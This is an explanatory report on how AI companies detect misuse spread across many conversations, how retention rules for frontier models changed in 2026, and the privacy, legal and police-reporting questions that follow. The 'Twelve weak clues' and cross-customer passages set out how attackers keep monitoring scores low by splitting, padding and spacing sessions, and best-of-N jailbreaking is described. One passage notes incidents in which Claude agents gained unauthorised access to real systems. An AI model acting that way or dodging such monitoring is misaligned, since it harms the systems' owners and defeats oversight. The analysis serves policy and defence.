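A classifier that scores one conversation at a time will miss an attacker who splits the work into requests that each look ordinary. To catch that attacker, a company has to keep earlier conversations and work out which ones belong together. Many business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting that term for its most capable models. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems that can search for misuse in conversations the customer stores.

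### Twelve weak clues

Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of session, such as one about how login pages handle errors, is three times as common among attackers as among other users. The odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at about 1 to 1,000,000, and each such session triples them.

After one session: 3 / 1,000,000, a probability of 0.0003 percent

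After twelve sessions: 3¹² / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.53, a probability of 0.53 / 1.53 ≈ 35 percent

Twelve sessions are a good reason to review the account, but one is not. Even twelve are weak grounds for a ban, because about two in three such accounts would belong to innocent users.

The multiplication assumes that each session is independent evidence. A professional security tester asks about login pages every week, so the twelfth session adds little to what the second one showed. If many innocent users work like that, the real probability after twelve sessions is well below 35 percent.

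An attacker can also keep the estimated probability of misuse low. Splitting the twelve sessions among four accounts leaves each account at 27 in a million. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days and the attacker runs one session a week, the company never holds more than five sessions, which raise the probability to only 243 in a million. Adding harmless sessions lowers the probability too. If 90 percent of attackers' sessions and 30 percent of other users' sessions look suspicious, each harmless-looking session divides the odds by seven, so two of them reduce the probability from 35 percent to about 1 percent.

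Detecting misuse spread over many sessions depends on linking the sessions as well as keeping them. Many businesses send all their users' requests to Claude through one account. They can choose whether to include an ID for each user, which Anthropic asks them to hash first, turning it into a code. Anthropic needs these IDs to distinguish twelve sessions by one person from one session by each of twelve people, but receiving them means it holds more data about each person.

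A company could keep only the classifier's scores and delete the text. Twelve scores are enough for the calculation above and reveal much less about a person than twelve conversations. But a score reflects only what the classifier could recognise that day. If engineers learn of a new attack method three weeks later, they can search for earlier uses of it only if the text was kept. Some requests are also suspicious only in combination. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

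In September 2026 Anthropic described an attack of this kind on about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

### The end of zero retention for the strongest models

Under its older zero data retention agreements, Anthropic ordinarily did not keep a customer's prompts and responses after the model had answered. It could still store them where it needed them to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers. Only customers Anthropic had approved could get these agreements.

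On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without some of the safeguards. It required 30 days of conversation retention for both. This made no difference to consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but organisations with zero-retention agreements could keep those terms only by staying on older models.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Espionage and data extortion campaigns also span many requests, but over a longer time. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. If software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't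 alter records each visit. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it, for example under a court order like the one against OpenAI. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

The rule caused most trouble for customers who used Claude through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and until then those developers had never seen the customers' data. That assurance had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic to use the two new models.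 The setting that allowed this went live at the same minute as the models, and customers' security teams got no advance notice.

Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time. The restriction seemed to be temporary.

Three days after the launch, a US export order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the retention rule as part of the company's safeguards. It conceded that the rule had "real costs for us with customers", but said the company needed the data to study jailbreaks and stop them. The argument about retention resumed when access returned on 1 July.

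### Leaving the data with the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. The announcement alluded to developers that had made customers accept retention, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

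Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from those customers. The retreat was partial, since the 30-day rule remains the default and has covered each new model of this class, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

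Both systems are now in use, but neither covers consumer accounts. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). It works on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. OpenAI lists its system among the retention options for approved customers and refers them to a technical white paper and a set-up guide.

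For now, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS no longer passes the stored text to Anthropic, but its own staff may review what the classifiers flag.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
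|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies Claude | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The company that stores the data, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company receives | The text, where its staff review a flag | The customer's report on the case | The category and severity of the alert |
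| Who reviews a flag | Approved staff at the company that stores the data | The customer's security team | The customer; OpenAI decides on penalties without seeing the text |
| If the customer is the wrongdoer | The reviewers can read the evidence | The alert goes to the wrongdoer | OpenAI can act on the signal, but the wrongdoer is alerted too |
| Main exceptions | Flagged content, legal duties | Suspected child abuse images, at least on Bedrock | Suspected child abuse images; Safety Retention |

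Anthropic lets customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. If a customer chooses all three, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. For each suspicious pattern, the software creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then looks up the conversations in its own storage and reports back.

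"Zero retention" now has a narrower meaning. It used to mean that the text could disappear after the model answered. Under the new systems somebody has to store it, as The Stack noted about Anthropic's. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a missed mortgage payment, the AI company keeps no copy, but the bank has to. The customer's other creditors, a divorce lawyer or an employee with a grudge may have more reason to look for the conversation at the bank than at Anthropic. The new systems mainly protect the business that signed the contract, and its users may end up with more of their conversations on file.

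#### What the keys protect

A customer that holds the encryption keys can cut off access and see who has used it. The AI company's software still sees the text, because it has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. The promise that no employee will read the text therefore depends on how the company runs that software.

Hardware can make the promise easier to check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali recommends confidential computing, which prevents even the machine's operator from reading a program's memory, and remote attestation, which proves to an outsider which program is running. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates matter a great deal for misuse detection because attackers change their methods. The classifier therefore has to change often, and each new version is a new program that the customer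 has to trust.

#### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the alert to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A company wants to know if a thief has stolen its password, an employee is planning a fraud, or its AI agent has broken into a database. Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, so agents that exceed their instructions are a realistic target for this monitoring.

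Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A fraud ring that obtained an eligible account through a front company would learn from the alert that the software had detected its pattern, and could then change its methods. Even an honest company has a reason to withhold information, because if its agent damaged another firm's systems, a frank report to Anthropic could later become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert or reports that nothing was wrong.

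OpenAI has a little more information because it receives the category and severity of each alert, and it can suspend an account on that basis. But it can't check whether the alert was correct. If a flagged account has a 35 percent chance of being guilty, as in the example, suspending every flagged account would punish about two innocent customers for each guilty one. A customer can appeal by showing OpenAI the conversations, so an innocent customer may have to give up its confidentiality to clear its name.

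Eligibility rules reduce the danger, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company may also withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement after misuse, and its classifiers still check every request under that arrangement. But those checks can miss misuse spread over many sessions, which is why retention was needed.

Monitoring can also fail to detect misuse spread across customers. Where a business uses Claude through Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Suppose an attacker with stolen credentials spreads the twelve sessions evenly over three businesses, one on each platform. Unless the three systems share their findings, each has only four sessions to examine, which gives a probability of 81 in a million.

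#### What the companies may still read

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model. It then normally applies what it calls Private Retention, keeping the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff can't access. In cases of severe risk it can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged conversations.

Safety Retention is the closest thing to a search power in any of these contracts. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer misusing the service could stop before anyone read its conversations. OpenAI also can't use it to recover conversations it never kept. Safety Retention is therefore probably better at deterring misuse than at uncovering it.

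Suspected child abuse images are the one firm exception to zero retention. OpenAI keeps them because American law requires it to report them, and AWS may also store and review them. Customers who rejected retention of their business data have evidently accepted this, perhaps because it affects hardly any of them.

The new designs also limit what developers can learn about attacks. Anthropic originally wanted the stored text partly to study jailbreaks. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its staff can't read that text, and the company isn't allowed to train classifiers on it. If attackers discover a new technique while using a hospital's account, Anthropic can learn the details only if the hospital shares them. It can still study text from customers on the default terms, so the loss is serious mainly for attacks that occur only inside large regulated companies.

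### Which objections rest on law

Customers gave many reasons for refusing the 30-day rule, and companies tended to present them all as compliance problems. Some were legal requirements that a new agreement could meet, and others were business preferences.

#### Health records

The objection with the clearest legal basis came from health care. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement with a vendor before giving it patient records to handle on the hospital's behalf. In this contract, the vendor accepts duties to protect the records. In June, one Bedrock user complained that their organisation had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. Without one, sending patient data to Anthropic would have been unlawful.

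But HIPAA doesn't require zero retention. OpenAI lets customers with a signed agreement process health data on certain services under both Private Retention and Safety Retention, even though it may keep the data. Anthropic's agreements likewise cover some configurations of its newest models. A signed agreement could therefore overcome the health objection, though the arrangement would be burdensome.

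#### Banks and law firms

Banks must supervise their vendors, and examiners check whether they do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a group of large banks and other critical firms spent months working with Anthropic on control of the data, including who would hold it and the keys, and when a person might look at it. The duty to supervise a vendor makes retention expensive, because the bank has to keep assessing the vendor's security, but it doesn't forbid the vendor to store data. Information about an unannounced merger is more sensitive, since securities law gives a bank strong reasons to limit who sees it.

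The law is unclear for law firms. Attorney-client privilege protects a client's confidential discussions with a lawyer, and showing them to an outsider can end that protection. Courts generally accept that a lawyer may use outside services such as a translator or a document host. But a reviewer at an AI company who opens a client's file to look for misuse isn't helping the lawyer, so a court might not extend the same acceptance to that review. Few firms would want to be the first to test this in court. According to Anthropic, pharmaceutical companies have a similar concern about drug-safety reports, which only trained and authorised staff may see.

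These objections are much more about human review than storage. Software that scans a privileged memo and deletes it after 30 days creates some risk, but a stranger who reads the memo creates far more. This helps explain why both companies gave up review by their own staff but kept automated analysis.

#### European data protection

The June rule created a good deal of paperwork in Europe. InfoQ lists amended data processing agreements, new entries in subcontractor lists and a review of the legal basis for each use. A company could reasonably call this burdensome, but it isn't a ban.

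The GDPR distinguishes a processor, which handles data on a customer's instructions, from a controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Customers treated Anthropic as a processor. Yet a developer that searches stored conversations for misuse of its own model is pursuing its own aim, which suggests that it is a controller. The customer would then need a legal ground for handing over the data, and the developer would need one for using it. If the customer stores the data and receives the alerts, it can more plausibly describe the monitoring as its own security measure, which may be one of the less obvious attractions of the new systems.

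European customers also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The security researcher Chris Farris raised this concern about Anthropic. Customers were already exposed because AWS is also an American company, but moving data from AWS to Anthropic added another company that could receive a demand. Customer-held keys help only to the extent that the American company can't decrypt the data.

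#### Preferences and promises

Microsoft's objection was at least partly commercial. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*, the company feared that employees would paste confidential code or business plans into Fable 5, which is made by Anthropic, a competitor. Privacy statutes do not protect Microsoft's product plans from a competitor it has chosen to buy from.

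Other companies were bound by promises to their own customers. To add another vendor that stores data, they had to notify those customers and revise contracts, sometimes thousands of them. These promises are legally binding, but the companies made them voluntarily and can renegotiate them. One German user of Bedrock called the rule a "deal breaker" for their organisation but cited no law.

These companies accepted retention once they controlled the storage, which suggests that law was seldom the obstacle. If a statute had forbidden them to keep the conversations for a month, storing them in a different cloud account would not have solved the problem.

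### Is 30 days too long?

The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no number of days, so the company has to show that keeping conversations for the full period helps it detect misuse that a shorter period would miss. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database (case C-77/21). The court held that making the copy could be lawful, but that the provider could not keep it for longer than the testing and repairs took.

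The twelve-session example shows how a company might argue. Suppose an attacker runs one suspicious session every three days.

| Period kept | Sessions on file | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 0.003 percent |
| 30 days | 10 | 6 percent |
| 60 days | 20 | more than 99.9 percent |

On these figures, keeping conversations for a week is useless and keeping them for a month is barely enough to justify a closer look, so the case for 60 days is better than the case for 30. But if the attacker ran two sessions a day, the company would have all twelve within a week and could delete everything older. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence from real cases about how long attacks last and how many the company would have missed with a shorter period. Anthropic has said publicly that effective detection needs data for "a meaningful period of time", which supports some retention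 but not 30 days in particular.

Thirty days is short compared with how long other security records are kept, and OpenAI already keeps its ordinary abuse logs for the same period. A European authority would probably accept that period for a model that can do serious harm. Three features of Anthropic's rule seem harder to defend.

Anthropic's retention rule covers everybody. The company keeps every conversation with a covered model, including a request to translate a menu. The EU's temporary law on scanning messages for child abuse allows services to keep data for up to 12 months, but only on suspected cases. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Keeping only flagged content is much easier to defend as data minimisation, but it can lose the harmless-looking steps that reveal a slow attack.

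The two-year period for flagged content is harder to justify than the 30 days. Most flags are false, so most of the people whose conversations are kept that long will have done nothing wrong. A company could meet the storage limitation principle by deleting a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer clears it. Anthropic also describes the 30 days in one place as a minimum, with automatic deletion afterwards, but the principle calls for a maximum.

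The default rule is hardest to defend when compared with its alternatives. Anthropic defends the rule by claiming that it has to keep the text. If its software can find the same patterns in data that the customer holds, without any Anthropic employee reading it, a regulator could ask why smaller customers get the more intrusive version. Anthropic could answer that a five-person firm has no security team to review alerts and may not want to pay for storage. That is a fair objection to relying on the customer for human review, but it doesn't justify opening a small firm's data to Anthropic's reviewers when the firm would prefer automated checks alone.

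Under the new systems, the customer is mainly responsible for justifying how long chats are kept. A bank that keeps its users' chats for 30 days because its AI supplier requires them for monitoring must still show that keeping them that long is necessary, and the supplier's technical requirements are not a legal obligation.

UK law has the same principle, and Canada's federal privacy statute similarly limits retention to what the purpose requires. American federal law sets no general limit, but California's privacy law bars larger businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they have disclosed.

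### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make it harder to spread misuse over several accounts, because an attacker who wants four accounts needs four people's documents. TechRadar reported that Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity in April 2026, for "certain capabilities" and as part of routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person has to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the documents and images, and Anthropic can view them there when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

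This data is more sensitive than most of what monitoring collects. If software turns the selfie into a template that identifies the face, the template is special category data under the GDPR, and the Illinois rule on faceprints applies too. The check also excludes people without an accepted physical document, who are more likely to be poor, displaced or undocumented. It can't stop an attacker who steals a verified user's password, so it can supplement conversation monitoring but not replace it.

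A passport also states its holder's nationality, which became important in June 2026, when the US export order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not separate users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The government revoked the order on 30 June, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality, in case of another order.

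Employers who build such controls can easily break the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that employers have discriminated unlawfully because they misunderstood export rules. Those rules generally treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, so an employer that reserves a job for citizens on export grounds excludes people the rules allow. The guidance was published alongside a settlement with General Motors over discrimination against non-citizens. The department advises employers to check only workers whose jobs involve controlled technology, and to keep that check separate from the usual check of permission to work.

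A French passport doesn't show whether its holder is also a permanent resident of the United States, so an AI company that had to apply the usual export definitions would need immigration papers from many of its users. The department's guidance covers workers but not customers, for whom the law is less clear. The EU's race equality directive doesn't apply to differences of treatment based on nationality, but a nationality check that mainly excluded one ethnic group could still lead to a claim of indirect discrimination. A company that rejects users because of where they were born, or because their names sound foreign, would have a much weaker legal defense than one that applies a specific government order to the people listed in it.

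## Reporting users to the police and other authorities

Banning a user who is planning violence does not stop the violence. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian privacy law would probably have allowed OpenAI to report the account, so whether the police were told depended mostly on the company's own threshold for reporting.

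### What OpenAI knew

The 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported that another 27 people were wounded.

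Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The letter said that the company's software had detected the account, and that staff had then checked whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had evidently missed, and reported it to the police.

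The people suing OpenAI claim instead that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's own lawsuit alleges that managers rejected that advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) also describes an internal debate that the company's leaders settled. No court has yet tested the claims about who recommended what.

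OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it changed the rules. If it changed them before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, provided it still had the conversations.

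By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the attack and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

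The analogy is poor for most users, because no employee reads their conversations. It fits this user better, because OpenAI's staff had read her messages and assessed how dangerous she was.

### The Canadian privacy investigation

Three months after the attack, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta criticised OpenAI for collecting too much personal data. Since 2023 they had been investigating how the company trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT.

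Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, potentially including people's health conditions, their political views and information about children, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. They also found that the company had not obtained valid consent and had launched ChatGPT without rules for deleting data. The consent finding covered both users' conversations and text scraped from websites, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. The regulators did accept that building a large language model is an appropriate purpose.

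The commissioners disagreed about whether OpenAI had done enough to resolve the complaint. The federal commissioner considers it conditionally resolved, while Quebec's considers it unresolved on consent. Alberta and British Columbia treat it as unresolved because their statutes require a consent for scraped data that OpenAI "cannot obtain", in the words of the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). OpenAI disagreed with the findings, according to AI Law Wiki's *Canada OpenAI Privacy Investigation 2026*. It had acknowledged that its training data contained personal information but called this incidental to its broader aims, Mondaq reports. It still agreed to several changes.

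Two of those changes affect monitoring. OpenAI has adopted formal schedules for deleting personal information, which limit how far back an investigator can look. It also promised to tell people who use ChatGPT without logging in that staff may review their chats, a notice that makes monitoring easier to defend.

Canada's privacy investigation of OpenAI concerned training. A company can stop training on conversations while still scanning them for threats and reporting those threats to the authorities. Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, called companies' duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026).

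British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating the attacker's use of ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce documents about its policies and its exchanges with the attacker. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

### What Canadian law allowed and what Parliament may require

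Canada's federal privacy statute has two exceptions that OpenAI could have used. A company may, on its own initiative, give a government institution personal information without consent if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime. It may also disclose information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Under the emergency exception, the company must promptly tell the user in writing about the disclosure, which could be dangerous if the user is armed.

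Violent fantasies with no sign of a plan might not meet either test. But if reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm, as the plaintiffs claim, a report would have been fairly easy to justify. OpenAI's letter does not cite any law that prevented one.

Neither exception requires a company to report anything. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that each AI company sets its own policy. She thinks Canada could require reports, but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". According to paNOW, she also said that any such law would have to be narrow enough to protect users' privacy.

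The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot operators to act responsibly, including through measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations" (Parliament of Canada). These measures cover violence as well as self-harm and suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Operators would also have to publish a safety plan describing any procedure for alerting the police to serious risks and how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A company with OpenAI's old threshold for alerting the police could apparently comply by describing it, unless later regulations set a stricter one.

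The bill would not require operators to search for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But an operator can hardly intervene in a crisis it has not detected. According to an opinion article in the Epoch Times, vague duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to protect themselves to the detriment of users. This prediction seems fair, since a company would expect more trouble for missing an attack than for making an unnecessary report. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

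### Disclosure rules in the United States

The Stored Communications Act limits disclosure of users' messages, but it lets a provider give their contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act doesn't require the provider to disclose them. The exception applies more clearly to a message about an attack tomorrow than to one about an attack at some unknown time. In Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting.

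Read literally, the exception also does not cover disclosures to foreign police such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A company could presumably report the emergency to the FBI, which could alert Canadian police. The Act restricts the disclosure of names and other account details less than the disclosure of message text, so a company could more easily tell foreign police who a user is than what the user wrote.

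All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues. On 3 December 2026 the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, partly because of the Act, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reports. OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, although the province opposed sealing. The ruling concerns only what OpenAI proved in one dispute about court records, so whether the Act covers chatbots remains open. If other courts held that it does not, companies could report threats more freely, but users would lose a federal limit on who companies may share their chats with.

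US federal law requires a provider that knows of apparent child abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. The largest companies can face fines of up to $1 million for repeated failures to report. The duty covers the same kinds of provider as the Stored Communications Act, so a finding that the Act does not cover ChatGPT would also cast doubt on whether this duty applies to it. For constitutional reasons, the statute specifies that providers do not have to search for the material.

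### Why a duty to search could spoil the evidence

A law that ordered chatbot companies to look for criminals could make those criminals harder to convict. The reasoning has four steps.

1. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If a company searches its users' chats for its own reasons and hands over what it finds, the amendment does not apply to the company's search.
2. The police may then look at what the company has already looked at. They generally need a warrant to go further, under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984).
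3. A company counts as the government's agent if the government compels the search or encourages it strongly enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, including tests that the rules merely authorised.
4. A statute that made companies scan every chat for crimes would therefore probably turn each scan into a government search without a warrant, mostly of people whom nobody suspected. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the chats, along with other evidence that the police found because of them.

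Congress avoided the problem by requiring companies to report child abuse material but not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court accepted that distinction and treated Yahoo's and Facebook's investigations as private.

Even when the company's search is private, officials can make the evidence inadmissible by searching further than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had flagged one image attached to an email because it matched a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and that its search went beyond AOL's. Later courts have disagreed about cases in which officials opened only the files the software had matched.

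| Case | What officials opened without a warrant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (2016) | An email and four images, of which software had matched one | A search beyond AOL's; the court later upheld the conviction because NCMEC acted in good faith |
| *Miller* (2020) | Matched files that no Google employee had opened | Lawful, because a match is almost certain to be right |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Four matched images that no Google employee had opened | Unlawful; the court threw out the conviction |
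| *Maher* (2024) | A matched image that no Google employee had opened | Unlawful, but the evidence stood because the police acted in good faith |

Chats would be harder for prosecutors to use than images, because a classifier's assessment of new text is far less certain than a hash match. If an employee reads a chat before reporting it, the police can read the same passages without going beyond the company's search. If nobody has read it, the police would be wise to get a warrant first, but a judge may doubt that a classifier's score justifies one, given that most flags are false. A report is therefore legally safest when an employee has checked the chat, but that arrangement also exposes the most user text to strangers. A system that keeps text from the company's staff, as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer some businesses, loses this legal advantage.

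The danger is easy to exaggerate. Courts can admit evidence that the police gathered in good faith, and excluding evidence matters only at trial. If a warning prevents a shooting, losing the prosecution may be acceptable. The Supreme Court also upheld the railway tests in *Skinner*, because they served safety instead of law enforcement. Lawmakers could defend compulsory scanning the same way, but *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) suggests that they would struggle if the results went to the police. In that case a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and shared positive results with the police. The Court held that doing so without consent or a warrant was unconstitutional, even though the ultimate goal was to get the women into treatment.

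California's companion-chatbot law is safer on this point, because referring users to a crisis line sends no evidence to a prosecutor. A legislature that wanted police reports could copy the child abuse statute and require companies to report only the threats they already know about. But a company could then avoid the duty by looking less carefully.

### Reporting suspected crime under the GDPR

In the EU, a company needs a legal ground to report a user, just as it needs one for the scan. The GDPR's preamble says that reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases should count as a legitimate interest, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. This seems to conflict with the Court of Justice's ruling that a company like Meta cannot, in principle, claim helping the police as its own interest. The two are consistent if a company may report a crime it comes across while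 protecting its service but may not search everyone's data on the police's behalf. If someone's life is in danger, the company can also rely on the legal ground of protecting vital interests.

Data protection law limits what the company can send and keep. Data minimisation favours sending the threatening passages and the user's contact details over sending years of conversations. If those passages reveal a mental illness, Article 9 raises the same problem as it does for scanning suicidal messages. Article 10 bars private companies from processing data about criminal offences unless EU or national law authorises it, so a permanent list of suspected offenders would be hard to defend.

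Some European laws require companies to report threats. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. It is enough that the crime is likely, even if it isn't imminent. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, which is debatable, OpenAI might have had to report a European user for messages like those it judged too vague to report in Canada. Germany's criminal code goes further and makes it an offence for anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder not to report it while it can still be prevented. These duties give a company a firmer legal basis for reporting than legitimate interest does, but neither requires it to search for threats.

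### Where to set the threshold

A company could in principle choose its threshold by comparing two kinds of harm. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, B the harm that a report would prevent on average if the user really is an attacker, and C the harm that a report does to an innocent user. A report does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If a company thinks that stopping an attacker is worth 999 needless police visits, it should report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. But if the police could stop only a tenth of the attackers they hear about, B is ten times smaller and the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. It would rise further if a flood of reports left officers no time to investigate any of them properly.

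Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the formula shows what is wrong with reporting only imminent threats. An attack planned for next year could be as deadly as one planned for tomorrow, and the police have longer to prevent it. The better argument for waiting until a threat is imminent is that many people who talk about violence months ahead never act, so an early report is more likely to be a false alarm.

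#### Would more reports prevent attacks?

Some evidence suggests that reports to the authorities could help prevent attacks. In 2021 the US Secret Service studied 67 foiled plots against American schools, and in every case somebody had come forward after noticing worrying behaviour. Because the study covered only foiled plots, it cannot show how often warnings fail. Most of those who came forward also knew the plotter, whereas a reviewer at an AI company sees only text and may not know whether the user is an armed teenager or a novelist.

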